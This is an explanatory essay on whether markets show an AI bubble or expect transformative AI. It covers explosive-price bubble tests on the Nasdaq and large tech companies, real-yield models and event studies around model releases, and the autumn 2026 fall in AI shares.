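Economists can run a statistical bubble test during a boom because it needs little more than prices, whereas checking a share price against the revenue that follows takes years. Central banks use such tests to monitor markets, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas applies the best-known one to house prices. For AI shares, results range from a bubble in nearly every large technology company to none in the market as a whole.

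### How the test works

Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the best-known test in 2015. It starts from the idea that an efficient share price moves roughly like a random walk, which means that the current price doesn't help predict the next change. But the part of a price above fundamental value pays no dividends, so investors who require 10% a year will hold it only if they expect it to grow by 10% a year. If they see a one-in-three chance each year that it will vanish, it has to grow by 65% in every year that it survives. As it becomes a larger part of the price, the whole price rises faster and faster, a pattern that statisticians call explosive growth.

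The test fits one equation to a stretch of monthly prices:

change in log price this month = a + b × log price last month + terms for recent changes + chance

If b is zero, the price is a random walk, perhaps with a steady upward drift. If b is negative, the price tends to return to a normal level. If b is positive, the price rises faster the higher it gets. Because the equation uses logarithms, shares that gain 3% every month have a b of zero, while shares that gain 1%, then 2%, then 4% have a positive b. The test statistic is b divided by its standard error, so a high value means chance is unlikely to explain the acceleration.

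Nobody knows beforehand when a bubble began, so the test covers every possible starting month. For each month in the data, it fits the equation to every stretch that ends in that month and exceeds a set minimum length, then keeps the highest statistic. Chen and colleagues ran it on the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq Composite from 1975 to 2005. With a minimum of just over three years, that makes about 56,000 overlapping stretches.

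The search tests so many stretches that some would look explosive by chance. Economists therefore simulate thousands of random walks of the same length and run the same search on each. The 5% critical value is the test statistic that only 5% of the simulated series exceed. The test indicates a bubble if the statistic for the real series exceeds this value. To date the bubble, economists compare each month's statistic with that month's critical value. The bubble starts when the statistic rises above the critical value and ends when it drops back below.

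The Nasdaq's highest test statistic was 2.199, just above the 5% critical value of 2.175 and well below the 1% value of 2.660. The test classed May 1996 and November 1999 to March 2000 as explosive. It therefore only just detected the dot-com boom, and it dated the main episode to the last five months of a rise that had lasted for years.

### When technology looks like a bubble

Chen and colleagues object that a correct price can be explosive too. In their model, the price already includes the full value of a technology's temporary lift to dividend growth. If investors know about the lift several years before it starts, its present value grows by about 3% a year as it gets closer. In the same model, overpricing also has to grow by about 3% a year relative to dividends, so a test that looks only at prices can't tell the two apart until dividends start to rise.

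Real investors learn about a technology gradually, which strengthens the pattern. Good news moves the price most at the beginning, when nearly all the benefit is still to come.

Chen and colleagues measured the problem by simulating share prices that included a technology but no bubble. A test with a 5% critical value should report a bubble in about 5% of such samples. The test reported a bubble in 93% of samples when they applied it to prices with the steady trend removed, and in 100% when they applied it to the ratio of price to dividends.

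A test that reports a bubble in 93% of the booms without one is almost useless. Suppose that half of all technology booms contain a bubble and that the test always detects it. A detection would then raise the chance of a bubble only from 50% to 52%. If the test reported a bubble in only 5% of the booms without one, a detection would raise the chance to 95%.

The real rate of false alarms is probably lower than 93%, because that figure depends heavily on the simulation's settings. Without the technology, the price-dividend ratio in the model is flat, so even a gentle hump stands out. In other simulations, which varied how much news investors receive about the technology, the rate for that ratio ran from 10.4% to 29.0%, still at least twice the intended 5%. The hump would also be weaker if adoption raised the return that investors require, as in Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, and it would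 disappear if each extra point of dividend growth raised the required return by a full point.

### Taking the technology out of the price

Chen and colleagues try to repair the test by removing the part of the price that technology explains. They measure technology by investment in information technology, patents granted, and total factor productivity. They estimate how the Nasdaq moved with these measures during a training period that they assume contains no bubble. They then use later values of the measures to predict the index, and run the test on the difference between the actual and predicted index.

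For the dot-com boom, the equation was trained on data from 1975–1990. Its predictions stayed close to the Nasdaq from 1995 to 1997, fell below it from about 1998 and matched it again by 2002–03. The May 1996 signal disappeared, leaving only December 1999 to March 2000 as explosive months. This result is sensible but fragile. The statistic of 1.952 exceeded only the 10% critical value, and only four of ten versions of the adjusted test, with different measures, time lags or training periods, detected a bubble.

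For the AI boom, the training period was 2006–2019 and the test covered prices up to the end of 2025. The test statistic was −0.275, below the 10% critical value of 1.810, so there was no sign of explosive prices. From 2020 to 2025 the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the prediction, and the furthest it rose above the prediction was 4%, in July 2023. One of the 11 versions of the test detected explosive prices, and that version included interest rates and other economic measures as well as technology.

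The contrast with the dot-com boom is less informative than it looks, because the unadjusted test also found no explosive behavior in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2025. The adjustment therefore had no AI signal to remove at the index level.

A boom can also raise the technology measures, because companies spend some of the money they get from selling expensive shares on equipment and research. If shares cost 50% more than their fundamental value, and this spending raises the predicted price by 30%, the test measures a gap of only 15%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a detected bubble is still evidence of speculation, because this feedback would have hidden part of it, but that failing to detect one does not rule speculation out. They found that share returns did not predict the technology measures during the booms, though this check could easily miss an effect that takes years.

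Feedback is a serious worry for AI because servers and chips for data centres count as IT investment. A 30% rise in IT investment is associated with share prices about 13% higher in the equation based on 1975–1990 data, and about 75% higher in the one based on 2006–2019 data. The later equation probably overstates the effect of IT investment, because interest rates fell between 2006 and 2019, which lifted share prices while IT investment was also growing. That equation would justify almost any share price during a data-centre boom. Chen and colleagues found in their own checks that the relationship was not stable in either period.

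They also tested seven large technology companies individually, adjusting each share price for the company's own revenue and research spending per share instead of the economy-wide measures. Before the adjustment, prices were explosive at some point for Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia. Nvidia had the highest test statistic, 4.155 against a 1% critical value of 2.657, and its price was explosive from January 2024 on. After the adjustment, Nvidia's statistic fell to 1.531, which is not significant, and the signals for Microsoft and Alphabet also disappeared.

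Tesla and Apple still showed explosive prices after the adjustment, but neither episode has much to do with generative AI. Tesla's was in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Apple's was in the early to mid 2000s, before the training period, and the equation is least reliable for those earlier years.

The result for Nvidia means that its share price kept pace with its revenue. That revenue could still fall, as Cisco's did after its shares peaked in March 2000.

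### Dating the boom company by company

Two of the economists who developed this family of tests found much more exuberance. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in six of the same seven companies, all but Apple, from December 2022 to January 2025. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), again reports bubbles in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia. But in the 2025 study the estimates for all the shares were close to the border between a random walk and explosive growth, so a different sample period could easily change the result.

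Changing volatility also causes false alarms. Share prices swing more in a boom, and a critical value that assumes constant swings is then too low. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adapted an older, related test to allow for this. They used daily share prices of 12 companies and set separate thresholds for the start and the end of an episode. An episode counted only if the statistic stayed above the starting threshold for two months in a row.

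The older test indicated a bubble in 11 of the 12 companies for 2022–2026, while the new version indicated a bubble in six of them. Like Chen and colleagues, Sarkar and Wells found no explosive behavior in the Nasdaq during the AI boom.

| Test | Nasdaq during the AI boom | Companies with explosive prices |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | explosive, December 2022 to January 2025 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla |
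| Chen and colleagues, unadjusted | not explosive | Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla |
| Chen and colleagues, adjusted | not explosive | Tesla (2020–21), Apple (2000s) |
| Sarkar and Wells | not explosive | Nvidia (2023–24); Alphabet, TSMC and Micron (from autumn 2025); Broadcom and Palantir (briefly) |

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Micron makes memory for them. The episodes for TSMC, Micron and Alphabet were still continuing when Sarkar and Wells's data ended in 2026. The overall pattern is plausible because investors seem to have bid up a few suppliers of scarce parts one after another, rather than every technology share at once.

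The evidence for any one company is weaker. Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's episode to November 2023–September 2024 in one place and January–August 2024 in another. Their confidence intervals for most of the companies include a random walk, and only Micron's lies entirely in the explosive range. About one random walk in ten would also pass the threshold, so roughly one false positive is likely among the 12 companies. Since they chose the companies with the highest market values in March 2026, the sample favours shares that had already risen a lot.

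Sarkar and Wells call these episodes bubbles, but their test uses no profit or revenue figures, so the word means only that the price accelerated. By their dating, Nvidia's bubble had just collapsed at the end of September 2024, meaning that the price had stopped accelerating. The company was then worth about $3 trillion, and thirteen months later it was worth $5 trillion. Its price in September 2024 was only about 25 times the profit it made in the year to January 2026.

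### Steep price rises and crashes

About half of the 40 steep price rises that Greenwood and colleagues studied ended in a crash, meaning a fall of at least 40% within two years. Advisor Perspectives' *Is It Possible to Identify Bubbles?* (2017) gives the chance of such a fall in a randomly chosen two-year period as 14%, so a crash was almost four times as likely after a steep rise.

Greenwood and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished the rises that ended in crashes from the others. Crashes were more common when the price had accelerated, when volatility had increased and when companies had issued many new shares. They were also more common when young companies had gained more than old ones and when prices across the whole market had risen relative to profits. Heavy trading accompanied both kinds of rise, so it did not help to distinguish them.

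The explosive-price tests measure something close to acceleration, so a detection may be a useful warning even when it can't show that a share costs more than its fundamental value. Other warning signs were weaker in the AI boom up to mid-2026. The five largest builders of data centres had paid for them mainly from their own earnings and borrowing, and much less by issuing new shares.

Forty cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent, since four come from the dot-com boom and four from the boom of 1929. Testing enough features on so few cases will turn up some that fit by luck. Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this, and at least five features still predicted returns. High volatility and share issues also predicted crashes in other countries between 1985 and 2014. The odds for a single industry remain rough, and even a correct warning tends to come months before the peak.

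### A correction with or without a bubble

Five economists at the European Central Bank argue that investors should expect a fall whatever the bubble tests show. In *The AI boom*, a post on the bank's blog that gives their own views, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) run no such test. They start from the high price of American shares relative to the past ten years' profit, a ratio that was close to its record in August 2026.

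If investors are overconfident, prices will fall when their confidence fades. Prices can also fall if investors are rational, because investors require a higher return once the whole economy depends on the technology, as in Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model. Andersson and colleagues conclude that a correction is likely in both cases, but that nobody can know when it will come and prices might rise much further first.

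When Gutierrez and Ready reran that model and let the economy adopt the technology at any time, prices did not fall, which undermines the case for a fall without overconfidence. Andersson and colleagues also allow that profits could grow enough to outweigh the higher required return and prevent a fall. Both points weaken the claim that a correction is likely even without a bubble. AI shares did lose value in autumn 2026, but the argument does not specify when prices would fall, so a fall in any other year would have fitted it equally well.

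The post is more convincing about the damage a fall would do. Households in the euro area hold about €440 billion of American technology shares, mostly through index funds, and many may not realise how much of their money depends on a few companies. If prices drop and savers withdraw, the funds have to sell, which pushes prices down further. Central banks also have less room to cut interest rates than they had after the dot-com crash.

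### Bubble tests and forecasts of use

Detecting a bubble in a technology's shares does not mean the technology will fail to spread. Chen and colleagues' adjusted test found explosive prices in the months before March 2000, yet internet use kept growing through the crash. Greenwood and colleagues found that sales growth in American industries did not help predict which steep price rises would end in a crash, so crashes are poor evidence about how fast an industry's market is growing.

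A negative result from the adjusted test isn't independent evidence that AI will spread, either. The test uses IT investment and patents to estimate what the price should be, and these measures already contain most of what the test could show about diffusion. Forecasters can look at them directly, along with surveys and revenue.

The tests also do not show how far a price is from fundamental value, and the price just before an explosive period may not be a good estimate of that value. The Nasdaq index was about 3,340 at the end of November 1999, just before its explosive months, and about 65% lower by September 2002. The test identified the final acceleration, but most of the later fall wiped out gains from before it.

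The tests are more useful for judging whether companies will be able to keep paying for new capacity. Based on past booms, an industry whose share prices have doubled and are rising faster has about a one-in-two chance of a crash within two years, and a crash makes it harder to raise money. After 2000 that hardly slowed the spread of the internet, because the fibre was already in the ground. AI equipment wears out much faster than fibre, and only about 56% of it would be left after two years without new spending. Companies that borrow to pay for data centres would have to cut back first, and the supply of computing power could then limit the use of AI even if demand kept growing.

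## What bond prices say about transformative AI

When Nvidia's shares rise, investors may have raised their forecast of its payouts or lowered their discount rate, and the share price alone can't show which. A government bond pays fixed sums on fixed dates, so if investors trust the government to repay, only a change in the discount rate can move its price.

An ordinary bond pays fixed sums, which buy less as prices rise, so its yield partly reflects the inflation investors expect. The payments on inflation-linked bonds, which the United States has sold since 1997, rise with consumer prices. Their yield is therefore a real yield, the yearly return after inflation. Real yields should change if investors come to expect transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on growth or on human survival, even though these bonds pay nothing from AI profits.

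### Growth, extinction and the real interest rate

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real yields whether people expect it to go well or badly. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years or expect to be dead by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher return.

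The mathematics follows one saver, who can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at the real rate r. Spending it is worth u′(C₀), the value of one more dollar to someone who already spends C₀ a year. Lending it brings 1 + r dollars next year, each worth u′(C₁). The saver marks that down for impatience, ρ, and for the chance of dying first, δ. If one choice were better, people would switch to it until the interest rate had removed the difference, so:

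u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × (1 − ρ) × (1 − δ) × average of u′(C₁)

An extra dollar matters less to richer people. Economists usually assume that u′(C) = C^(−γ), where γ is risk aversion. At γ = 1, doubling a person's spending halves the value of an extra dollar, and at γ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. If spending grows by g a year on average, with a standard deviation of s, the equation simplifies to roughly:

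r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²s²

With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, certain growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. With γ at 2, the rates are 5% and 61%. With γ at 1 again, growth of 2% combined with a 10% yearly risk of extinction gives 13%. A long-term yield is roughly the average of the rates for each year, so if investors were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30% in twenty years, the 30-year real yield would already be about 12%.

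The last term lowers the rate because people save more when they are unsure of their future income. It is tiny in normal times, but AI could make it large. Suppose someone expects spending to rise by 30% or fall by 20% next year, with equal chances. Average growth is then 5%. If that growth were certain, the real rate would be 6%, but with this much uncertainty it is about zero.

The same equation shows why share prices are harder to interpret. With steady growth, the multiple of next year's payout is still 1 ÷ (r − g), but r now rises with g. If impatience and an allowance for risk together contribute 5 percentage points to r, doubling growth from 2% to 4% raises the multiple from 25 to 33 when γ is 0.5, leaves it at 20 when γ is 1, and cuts it from 14 to 11 when γ is 2. Economists commonly use values of γ from 0.5 to 5. Fear of extinction also lowers share prices, while hope of growth may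 raise them, and a government might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI.

### What a given AI forecast would add to yields

In a January 2023 post, the first version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated the 30-year real yields implied by forecasts of AI. Their baseline, taken from a well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, was a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year after 2036. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would kill everyone. If it didn't, they assumed growth would jump to 30% a year, compared with 1.8% without transformative AI.

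| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (the baseline) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

These figures follow a rule of thumb that a bond's yield has to rise by about the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. Investors treat its arrival much as they would a default, because a bond's payout is worth almost nothing to people who are dead or extremely rich. A 50% chance of arrival within five years is about 13% a year, and the model adds 13.0 points to the yield. Because the payout is worth so little in either case, the model's yield is nearly the same for good and bad outcomes. Moving the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raised it only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

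The model predicted a 30-year real yield of 2.8% even with no chance of transformative AI, but the actual yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so only the differences between the model's predictions mean much. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were rejecting timelines of ten years or less, and this is well founded because no plausible correction to the model would eliminate a 6.5-point difference. The evidence against a 10% chance by 2043 is far weaker, since a half-point difference is smaller than the model's error.

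### Evidence from 89 countries

If the theory holds, real yields should be higher where forecasters expect faster growth. Chow and colleagues tested this with ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. They measured real yields either from inflation-linked bonds or by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, then adjusted for default risk.

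When the growth forecast rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53 across twelve estimates. At that average, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points. That is about half of what the formula gives with γ at 1, but real rates in the data of their 2023 post never went above 5%.

Growth forecasts explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates, however. Chow and colleagues also left out any observation in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so applying the result to a change of 28 points means extrapolating far beyond their data. Studies using short-term rates or other measures of inflation have found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. Since growth and interest rates both drifted down for decades in rich countries, part of the correlation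 may come from two trends with separate causes.

There is less evidence on extinction, because nobody has measured how that risk changed in the past. The best available studies concern individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People seem to save and invest less when they expect to die sooner, though few of the people studied are the investors who set bond yields.

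Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the theory also has exceptions, because growth "is not really one thing". A person who is ten times richer in 2050 may still badly want another dollar if it buys cures and experiences that don't exist today. Growth would then not discourage saving, and yields could stay low. Chow and colleagues accept this possibility, but add that yields would still rise if people feared extinction.

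### Whether anyone can profit from being right

Critics of the argument say that yields could stay low even if well-informed investors expected transformative AI soon. Those investors could sell bonds short, but they would profit only if other people came to agree with them in time and yields rose. An investor who collects the winnings the day before everyone becomes rich or dies gains nothing. Anyone buying the bet a day earlier would know this, and so would anyone buying it the day before that. Informed investors would therefore spend a little more instead of shorting bonds, and yields would move only when tens of millions of ordinary savers changed their habits.

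Chow and colleagues answered an early version of this objection by arguing that yields can rise years before the technology arrives, as long as it doesn't appear suddenly. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds loses about 60% of its value when yields rise by three percentage points, so anyone betting against it could make a large profit. They estimated that $1 trillion or more was at stake in American government bonds.

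The second answer doesn't depend on other people changing their minds. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year can borrow $10 at no interest and expect to repay $5 on average. Borrowing stays attractive to them until the interest rate reaches 100%. If enough people reasoned this way, their borrowing would push rates up.

Both answers work in principle but need a lot of money behind them. Banks lend against income and property, so a few thousand convinced people can't borrow enough to affect the world's interest rates. A reader of the post raised a simpler problem, that traders may never have put a probability on transformative AI, in which case yields can't reflect one. That was a fair worry in January 2023, but it is weaker now that AI has dominated financial news for almost four years. Even so, investors who expect rapid progress can buy AI shares more easily than they can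 bet against bonds. Low yields are therefore good evidence that most savers don't expect transformative AI soon, but weaker evidence about what the best-informed investors expect.

### Yields around 30 model releases

Real yields move for many reasons, so their level is hard to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead examines how yields changed around days when investors learned something about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If these releases bring transformative AI closer, yields should have risen around them.

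Long-term yields fell around AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall usually began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside testers had already seen some of the models.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the fall in yields by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each year, and measuring yields around those dates. They first compared yields 15 trading days before and after each release. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found about a 4% chance of a fall this large if releases had no effect. With a window twice as long, the chance was 13%. A second test, which slides the whole series of yields along the calendar, gave 8% and 15% for the two windows. Taken alone, these results are only suggestive.

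The evidence is stronger when the releases are split by how forecasts of AI progress moved around them. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, volunteers predict when someone will announce the first general AI system. Their median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Almost all of the fall in yields came around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. After the same correction, the chance of a fall that large arising by luck was under 1% in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

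Other explanations for the timing don't fit well. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis without each possible set of one, two or three releases, including sets with GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Yields still fell around the good-news releases, though the result was not statistically significant in some of these smaller samples. The fall also remained when they controlled for economic surprises and market volatility.

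The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently around AI releases than around random dates. If investors were learning about AI from these releases, they were apparently changing their view of the economy more than their view of Nvidia's profits, or share prices already reflected the news.

### What the simple model implies

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the fall with a model much like the equation above, in which one typical investor sets all prices. In this model, lower real yields mean lower expected growth, a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, or more uncertainty. An extreme outcome is either human extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering.

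The model separates uncertainty from the other two by comparing maturities. Uncertainty about long-run growth builds up over time, so an increase in it should lower yields more at longer maturities. Yields fell by about the same amount at every horizon beyond ten years, so uncertainty seems to have played little part.

That leaves a fall of 0.098 percentage points per release. If growth explains all of it and risk aversion is 2, the average release cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points (0.098 ÷ 2). If extreme outcomes explain all of it, the average release cut the yearly chance of such outcomes by 0.098 percentage points.

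Investors must have changed their minds about more than the likelihood of extreme outcomes, probably about long-run inflation too. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day would both be worthless after human extinction, so a change in that risk should move both prices by the same proportion. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds gained relative to inflation-linked ones.

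Added up over 30 releases, the numbers are hard to believe. Expected annual growth would have dropped by 1.47 points, which is most of the growth rich countries normally have. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have dropped by 2.93 points, so investors in 2022 would have had to put that chance at 2.93% a year or more, which is at least 59% over thirty years. But the whole 30-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, which by the rule of thumb is too low to include such a risk. Either news between releases pushed the other way or the model is wrong, as Andrews and Farboodi suspect.

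### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Several economists have proposed reasons why yields could fall while expected growth rises. One is that the gains may go to people who don't set bond prices. Maresca, an economist at New York University, has argued both sides of the question. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that a household's wealth will decide how much AI labour it controls once the technology arrives. In the model, households race to get rich beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

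Maresca's 2026 paper reaches the opposite result. According to its abstract, printed in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors require on shares grows from 6 percentage points to more than 20. In this account, AI moves wealth towards shareholders. Workers who own no shares fear for their wages, so they save more and put the money in safe bonds.

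For example, suppose shareholders do 40% of all spending and expect theirs to grow by 20% a year, while everyone else expects theirs to fall by 3% a year. Total spending would then grow by about 6% a year. But if the second group sets the price of bonds, the real interest rate would be about −2%, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1.

The weak point is that shareholders who expect to be 20% richer next year should gladly borrow at −2%, and their demand would push the rate back up. Chow and colleagues made this point in 2023, arguing that the wishes of the rich count most because prices weight investors by wealth. For rates to stay low, something has to keep the shareholders from borrowing, such as a fear that the AI gains will never arrive. Blockworks quotes Maresca as describing the two papers as marking out "the range of theoretical possibilities". Because that range includes both near-zero and 16%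 interest rates, the theory is little help in interpreting yields.

According to Andrews and Farboodi, the MIT economist Caballero proposes a savings glut as an explanation. Rising AI shares make rich households richer, and rich households save a larger part of their wealth. Their savings push interest rates down, which raises share prices further and helps pay for more investment in AI. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one allows everyone to expect better times. It would also mean that part of the rise in AI shares results from earlier rises.

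Both explanations depend on gains on shares, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia did not rise unusually around the releases, so shareholders did not become noticeably richer on those dates. The explanations may still apply to the AI boom as a whole, or to gains in companies that had not listed their shares.

A third reason, from *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, is that faster growth makes government debt safer. Tax revenue rises with the economy, but most spending does not. Using Congressional Budget Office rules of thumb, they report that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue and save only $43 billion on spending set by law, such as pensions.

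In their calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth adds $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, which was worth about $32 trillion. If investors priced this in fully, ordinary yields would fall by about 0.7 points. In an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around the releases. By this calculation, each release raised expected growth by only about 0.013 points a year, which is much more believable than the simple model's estimate.

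Their account also depends on Congress, because the gain reaches bondholders only if Congress saves it. Congress spent the surpluses of the late 1990s on tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. Andrews and Farboodi also found little support for the idea in other prices. Insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, but its price hardly moved around the releases. Yields on corporate bonds fell too, although a safer government doesn't by itself make companies safer.

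None of the three explanations accounts for why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 good-news releases, and still rose by 0.5 points around the other 13. Most of these changes date from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast afterwards settled above 95% and had little room to move.

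### Open-weight releases

All four companies in that sample keep their leading models closed, so customers can use the models but not download them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from developers such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The changes are measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after.

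| | Change in ordinary 30-year yield | Change in inflation-linked 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 24 closed models | down 0.13–0.18 points | down 0.07–0.10 points |
| 23 open-weight models | up 0.11–0.15 points | up 0.07–0.09 points |

Across all 47 releases, the effect on yields was close to zero, because the falls around closed releases and the rises around open ones roughly cancelled out. The totals are therefore no longer implausible. These opposite movements also undermine any theory that AI progress in itself lowers yields, since closed and open models use much the same technology.

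Björkegren suggests that the difference may come from who invests. A better closed model mostly helps its owner, while a better open one lets thousands of firms build on it, and those firms may have to borrow to do so. Investors may also expect open models to spread the gains more widely. That would fit Maresca's theory, in which yields fall because the gains go to a few.

Chance could plausibly explain all of these results. The rises after open-weight releases are less certain than the falls after closed ones, and in several of Björkegren's checks they are hard to tell from the ordinary trend. Many releases also fall within weeks of each other. For example, closed models from Google and OpenAI came out ten and eleven days after DeepSeek's R1, so the same days count towards both the open and closed groups. Björkegren's regression assumes that the effects of overlapping releases add up.

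The two studies also disagree. Andrews and Farboodi's best evidence comes from comparing releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier with those that moved them later, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference between the two groups. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good news, though the result was less significant. Yields probably move around AI releases, but neither the cause nor the direction for AI as a whole is settled.

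### Yields in early December 2026

By late 2026 US bond yields were at their highest for a generation. The 30-year Treasury yield briefly reached its highest level since 2002 on 30 September (Rao, *US Treasury yields near 25-year highs*, 2026). The ten-year yield was 4.92% on 27 November (Morningstar, *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise*, 2026). It reached 5.08% on 3 December and slipped to 5.02% the next day, when the two-year yield was 4.8% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

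Those are nominal yields. If investors expected inflation of 2.25–2.75% a year over the decade, the ten-year real yield in early December was about 2.3–2.8%. In a 31 March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. That was 1.15 points above its level at the end of 2022.

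Inflation best explains the latest rise in yields. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* traced the jump in September to fears that rising inflation would force the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Oil was still above $80 a barrel in early December, and supplies from the Middle East were under threat. European yields also rose on 27 November, partly because of oil. But inflation can't explain the whole increase since 2022, because real yields, which exclude it, had already risen by March.

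The two-year Treasury yield of 4.8% mostly reflected what traders expected the Federal Reserve to do. In early December they saw about a 95% chance that it would raise its rate by a quarter of a point on 8–9 December, and they expected two more rises in 2027. The ten-year yield was only slightly higher, which implies that investors were accepting about 5.1% a year for the eight years after the first two. If they had expected growth to take off in the early 2030s, the yield for those later years should have been far higher.

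Policy has less influence on a 30-year yield. If the Federal Reserve held real rates two points higher for three years, the average over thirty years would rise by only 0.2 points. For the yield to rise 1.15 points, investors must also have expected higher rates for decades or demanded a higher return for locking up their money. Heavy government borrowing or fear of future inflation could cause either.

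AI is a third possible cause of the rise in rates, and it could raise them even if nobody expects transformative AI. Halperin attributes most of the rise to monetary policy and inflation, but he thinks borrowing by AI companies is probably pushing rates up too. He cites a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for the same savings.

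Faster expected growth could also be part of the cause. In the cross-country data, a rise of 1.15 percentage points in the real yield is associated with about two percentage points more growth a year. Halperin himself says that growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates because so many other things affect them.

Daily movements in bond yields don't settle whether investors expect transformative AI. Yields rose on 1 December after American shares had recovered, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026), and fell on 4 December along with AI shares. Chow and colleagues would predict both movements if investors were revising their hopes for AI. But investors often buy government bonds when shares fall for any reason, which lowers yields, and the report on 4 December that American employment had unexpectedly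 shrunk would have lowered them anyway.

Bond yields put a rough limit on how likely investors think transformative AI is. If AI had caused the entire rise in the 30-year real yield since 2022, the rule of thumb would imply an extra yearly chance of about 1.2%, or 29% over thirty years. Inflation, central banks and government borrowing surely caused some of the rise, so the true figure is probably well below that, unless uncertainty about AI or heavy saving by the newly rich is holding yields down. If investors saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, the real yield would have to be about 15%.

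## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The S&P 500 set a record on 6 October 2026. By 20 November it had fallen more than 10% (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*), and several of the largest suppliers of AI equipment had lost about half their value. Over the same weeks, AI models improved and Anthropic's sales kept growing. Investors had changed some part of their forecast, but probably not their view of what the technology could do.

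### From the October record to 4 December

On 5 November, shares in companies tied to data-centre construction fell so far that the Associated Press called it a wipeout in *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Two days earlier, voters in the American midterm elections had elected several candidates who wanted to slow that construction. Nvidia also faced a scandal over its co-founder Jensen Huang. Between the start of the scandal and 20 November, its shares lost more than 30% by one count and more than 25% by another, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

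Anthropic listed its shares on Thursday 19 November, while AI shares were falling. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which made the sale the largest IPO ever (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The Nasdaq Composite rose more than 1% after they opened (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), but the S&P 500 ended the day lower.

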